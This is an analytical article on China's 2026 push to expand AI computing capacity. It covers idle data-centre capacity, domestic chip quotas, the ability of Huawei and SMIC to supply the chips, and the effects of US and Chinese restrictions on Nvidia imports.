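The official rate measures the share of racks that are filled, regardless of how much their servers are used. A data centre full of AI servers could therefore report 100% even if it had no customers. If 71.4% of the racks were full and their servers were busy half the time, the data centre would be doing about 36% of the work it had space for. The rate also covers data centres of all kinds, so it is a poor guide to the use of AI chips in particular.

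Critics blame local governments for much of the idle capacity. Schaefer says these governments were building to meet targets for digital development. Xia agrees that some data centres are short of capacity while others have idle machines. The clearest figure for use before central scheduling is under 50%, for the supercomputing internet, but it covers only one network and can't safely be applied to the whole country.

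Machines can sit idle even when computing is in short supply. State television reported in May that computing was tight overall, with high prices and a mismatch between regions. In *稀缺资源变普惠要素 算力网开启一体化调度周期* (2026), Li Li, president of the data-centre company Runze, told Securities Times that good computing in particular was scarce.

Schaefer sees the network as a way to get more work from scarce chips, but how much more depends on why chips are idle. If customers cannot find them, a platform could help a great deal. Raising their use from 50% to 75% would produce as much extra work as increasing the number of chips by half. For the 2,592 EFLOPS of September 2026, that would be equivalent to adding about 1,300 EFLOPS, or most of a year's construction. If the chips are idle because they are slow or hard to program, better dispatch will recover much less.

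Demand is rising quickly. Chinese AI models handled more than 140 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) a day in March 2026. By the end of June, the figure had passed 500 trillion, NDA head Liu Liehong said, according to 王. Computing capacity grew by only 16% over those three months. Models that need less computing per token, or a change in counting, may account for part of the gap, but many chips are probably busier than they were.

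### From building to use

Officials accept much of the criticism and say policy has changed. He Baohong, chief engineer of CAICT, says attention has moved from building facilities to whether companies can find and use them, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). "Computing supermarkets" list services from several suppliers in one place. "Computing banks" are meant to pool resources and make them easier for small firms to obtain.

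Local governments also offer computing vouchers, subsidies that cover part of a firm's bill for rented computing. Chongqing plans to combine them with loans and encourages its districts to add vouchers of their own. An entrepreneur in Chengdu told People's Daily that renting remote computing through a local platform had halved his costs. Vouchers can bring customers to an idle data centre, but they make demand harder to judge because some firms may leave when the subsidy ends.

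In spring 2026, the three state carriers took a different approach and began selling packages of tokens to individuals and companies. The customer pays for a model's output, and the carrier decides which chips to use and where. A small firm that only wants to use an existing model can then avoid dealing with incompatible chips and file transfers. The animation studio, which has its own software and large files to move, would still need the network.

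## Can Chinese chips supply the buildout?

Chinese chipmakers can probably supply most of the buildout, at least in raw computing power. MIIT's 2030 target requires about 1,700 EFLOPS of new capacity a year, and a rough estimate from 2026 sales puts the Chinese contribution at around 1,000. To close the gap, China has to produce larger quantities of advanced chips and the memory they use. Training the largest models is harder, because Nvidia's chips and software still have a clear lead for that work.

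### Published aims and reported quotas

The published plans call for better Chinese chips but set no quota for using them. In the AI Plus opinions, the State Council asks for breakthroughs in AI chips and their software, and promises long-term capital and government purchasing for AI in general. The five-year outline is more forceful. In EUCLERA's translation, planners promise "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits and several other weak points in China's supply chains. The outline's list of frontier research projects, Box 8, includes high-performance AI chips and their basic software. Planners also want an independent base of hardware and software, and more government purchasing of domestic technology.

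The outline also tells officials to put new technology into use early, so that experience leads to better versions. A data centre that buys a mediocre Chinese chip therefore helps carry out the plan, even if a foreign chip would have worked better.

Quotas for Chinese chips appear only in press reports. In June 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, described the data-centre blueprint, under which Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the underlying technology, including AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* describes two earlier rules. In August 2025, Beijing reportedly told data centres to buy at least half their chips from Chinese suppliers. By November it had reportedly barred foreign AI chips from state-funded projects and told builders of sites less than 30% complete to remove any they had installed.

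If the November ban still applies, an 80% rule for a state-backed network would be looser than the existing rule. The blueprint may also cover privately funded sites, or the 80% may refer to all equipment, not just chips. A quota on all equipment would be easier to meet because China makes plenty of servers, cables and cooling equipment.

### Who sells the chips

Across the whole market, Chinese companies are already close to 80%. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reports these estimates from TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm:

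| Share of China's AI server market | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon | 46% | 56% |
| Chips designed by Chinese internet companies | 20% | 23% |
| Nvidia, AMD and other foreign suppliers | 34% | 21% |

A high share doesn't require high output, though. If Beijing kept out every foreign chip, the Chinese share would be 100%, but the country could still be short of computing power.

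Estimates of individual companies' shares vary widely. IDC, another research firm, puts Nvidia at 34% and Huawei at 28% in 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei's Eric Xu says its Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, although the company admits that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. Hart's *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (2026) gives a projection of roughly 60% for Huawei by the end of the year. Analysts may be counting different things, such as chips, servers or money. TrendForce gives no separate share for Cambricon because it groups the company with the other Chinese suppliers.

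### The supply sum

Huawei's Atlas 900 A3 supernode has 384 Ascend 910C chips and is rated at 300 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision, or 0.78 PFLOPS per chip. At that rating, adding 1,700 EFLOPS a year would take about 2.2 million chips a year.

Newer chips change the calculation. In a September 2025 roadmap, Huawei rated the Ascend 950, planned for 2026, at 1 PFLOPS for 8-bit calculations and the later Ascend 960 at 2 PFLOPS. Halving those speeds gives the approximate 16-bit ratings below.

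| Chip | PFLOPS at 16 bits | Chips a year for 1,700 EFLOPS | Chips a year for 80% of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.78 | 2.2 million | 1.7 million |
| Ascend 950 | about 0.5 | 3.4 million | 2.7 million |
| Ascend 960 | about 1.0 | 1.7 million | 1.4 million |

The newer 950 does worse than the 910C when compute is measured at 16 bits. Huawei designed it to be fast with shorter numbers, which suit inference, and a 16-bit total doesn't include that extra speed. A data centre full of 950s could therefore serve more users than you would expect from its official EFLOPS.

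Huawei alone cannot supply these quantities yet. It shipped around 812,000 chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Even if all of them had been 910Cs, they would have provided about 630 EFLOPS, or 37% of a year's requirement.

IDC's figures suggest that companies other than Nvidia, most of them Chinese, would sell roughly 2.0 to 2.7 million AI chips in China in 2026 if sales continued at their first-half pace. In those six months, suppliers sold 1.016 million AI chips that were not GPUs (graphics processors, the type Nvidia makes). That was more than the number of GPUs sold, so the total was below 2.03 million. If Nvidia's 34% share refers to chips sold in the same period, the other types made up at most 66%, and the total was at least 1.54 million. Doubling that range gives 3.1 to 4.1 million chips for the full year, of which companies other than Nvidia would sell 66%.

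That appears to match the 2.2 million in the first row of the table, but many of these chips are much slower than a 910C. China added about 1,540 EFLOPS in the year to September 2026 across 3.1 to 4.1 million chips, an average of only 0.4 to 0.5 PFLOPS each. If Chinese chips were as fast as the average, they provided about two-thirds of the new capacity, or roughly 1,000 EFLOPS.

On this estimate, Chinese output has to rise by about two-thirds to supply the whole buildout, or by a third to supply 80% of it, and then stay at that level until 2030. The estimate could be far off, because operators install chips months after buying them and may not all report capacity at the same precision. But the industry has several years to expand and could achieve the required increase. Faster designs would also help if factories could make them in similar numbers.

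### Why output is hard to raise

Advanced chips are the first constraint. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes its best chips with a process called N+2, roughly equivalent to the 7-nanometre generation that Taiwan's TSMC introduced in 2018. American-led export controls deny SMIC the machines that print the finest patterns in a single step. It can get similar results with older machines by printing in several passes, but each pass takes time and can add defects. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 93% of this production capacity is in use and that every approved Chinese chip designer is competing for the rest.

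Memory may limit supply just as much. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. To generate each token, the processor has to read much of a language model from memory, so slow memory leaves the processor idle. China makes little HBM, which limits how many Ascend chips Huawei can assemble even when SMIC delivers the processors.

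Huawei is developing its own memory to narrow the gap and expects to sell the Ascend 960 in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026). It has brought the training version forward by nine months but admits that supply cannot keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). The earlier launch date is therefore only modest evidence that Huawei can deliver more chips.

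Software is a separate obstacle that new factories won't remove. Most AI developers have written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's system for running calculations on its chips, and have had more than a decade to find its faults. A company that moves to Ascend has to adapt its code, replace some of its tools, and work out why programs run slowly or fail. For inference, it can do this once per model and use the result millions of times. Switching is riskier for training, because engineers keep changing the program and a fault can waste weeks of work on thousands of chips.

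Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, tried training on Huawei hardware after officials encouraged it to, but eventually returned to Nvidia. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, finds the same pattern across the market. One company's experience with an earlier generation of chips is limited evidence, but DeepSeek has strong engineers, and a less skilled team would probably have had more trouble.

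### More chips in place of better ones

Hart estimates that a 910C delivers 60–70% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 on inference. It is only about a seventh as fast as the much newer B300 when the B300 works with 4-bit numbers. Huawei tries to compensate with supernodes, which connect many chips through faster links than an ordinary network. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split it across many, and the chips must constantly exchange partial results. Ordinary network links would leave them idle for much of the time. The supernode's faster links avoid most of that waiting, so a large group of weaker chips can match a smaller group of strong ones.

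Huawei's Atlas 900 A3 provides 300 PFLOPS, compared with about 180 for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, but it uses more than five times as many chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's machine draws about 560 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's. It therefore uses 2.3 times as much power per unit of computing.

China can afford the electricity. One Huawei supernode draws about 320 kilowatts more than Nvidia hardware of equal speed. At Inner Mongolia's price of 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, with a fifth added for cooling and other overheads, the extra power costs about 1.2 million yuan ($170,000) a year, or about 3,000 yuan per chip. The larger problem is that supernodes make up for weak chips by using more of them, and China is short of chips. Huawei now advertises an architecture for joining a million processors, which is more than it shipped in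 2025.

Chinese companies can still fill very large sites. Sugon's cluster of 100,000 domestic chips would provide 78 EFLOPS if each chip matched a 910C. Another site, in Zhengzhou, has tens of thousands of domestic chips. China Telecom has tendered for about 5,248 servers, which would hold about 42,000 chips at eight per server. These are large orders for any one supplier, but the pace needed for 2030 is equivalent to adding a Sugon cluster every 17 days.

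### Nvidia's chips and two sets of restrictions

China could fill part of the gap with imports, but the US and Chinese governments both restrict them. In January 2026 the United States began case-by-case reviews of applications to export Nvidia's H200, which has the same processing speed as the H100 but more memory. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

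In July, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler said that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries by August. But most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

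Two unnamed people told Reuters that by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. If the stockpile is real, Beijing is holding back nearly 600 EFLOPS, more than a third of what the 2030 target requires in a year.

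But this figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If that money paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000. A year earlier, an eight-chip H200 server sold for about 2 million yuan in mainland China, or roughly $37,000 per chip. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales elsewhere or in another quarter, but the stockpile could also be much smaller than 600,000 chips.

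On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Reuters reported in October that Chinese companies had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow. Even at an assumed 0.25 PFLOPS each, these cards would add 750 EFLOPS if all arrived. Imports could therefore still raise the official total substantially.

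Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, and a US rule that took effect on 19 November limits this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China.
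- Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence for advanced chips, with an exception for American companies.
- Foreign factories have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

BIS (2026), the American export-control agency, says the aim is to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. The threshold for "significant" computing works out at about 0.75 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision, or some 760 H200s, far fewer than a company would use to train a leading model.

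The rule also matters for a less noticed proposal in the five-year outline to explore computing facilities abroad. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the rule could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If that is even roughly right, Chinese companies use a great deal of computing abroad that China's EFLOPS total probably leaves out. Losing that computing would not make the 2030 target harder to reach, but more customers would compete for the same chips in China.

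The provision on factories could affect supply more directly. Some Chinese companies rely on foreign factories to make the chips they design, and would have to turn to SMIC if they lost access to them. Investors expect Chinese suppliers to gain overall. Shares in chip equipment, packaging and memory companies had surged by 1 December, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026).

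### Does guaranteed demand help?

Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise says that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware, Technopolis News reports. There is a good argument for this, since a chip factory takes years to build and pays off only if it stays busy. Investors therefore want to know that customers will still be there if Washington relaxes its rules. Every customer forced onto Ascend chips also finds faults and adapts software that later customers can use. Revenue is already growing at Biren, a smaller Chinese chip designer, which took in $184 million in the first half of 2026, nearly 2,000% more than a year earlier, according to Hart.

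Chinese chipmakers have enough customers at the moment. SMIC's advanced production is almost full and Huawei cannot meet its orders, so forcing more buyers towards them will mostly lengthen the queue or raise prices in the short run. Meanwhile, a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China by the end of October, about three times the price a year before. That price reflects both American and Chinese restrictions, and the buyers who pay it evidently do not consider Chinese chips an adequate substitute.

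Guaranteed demand therefore helps factories that will open in 2028 or later more than it helps data centres that need chips now. It could also lead to waste. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, has compared the rush to build data centres to building highways before there is traffic, although SMIC profits from the rush.

Officials seem to be trying to limit the damage by treating training and inference differently. The Information reported in July that they would let Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy a limited number of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference. This makes sense given the software problems. If inference reaches 85% of demand by 2030, as Liu Wenqiang forecasts, China could in principle get 80% of its computing from Chinese chips and still do all its training on foreign ones. But Nvidia has stopped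 shipping the H200, and 200,000 of them would provide only about 200 EFLOPS, so Chinese AI companies may have to train on domestic chips well before they would choose to.
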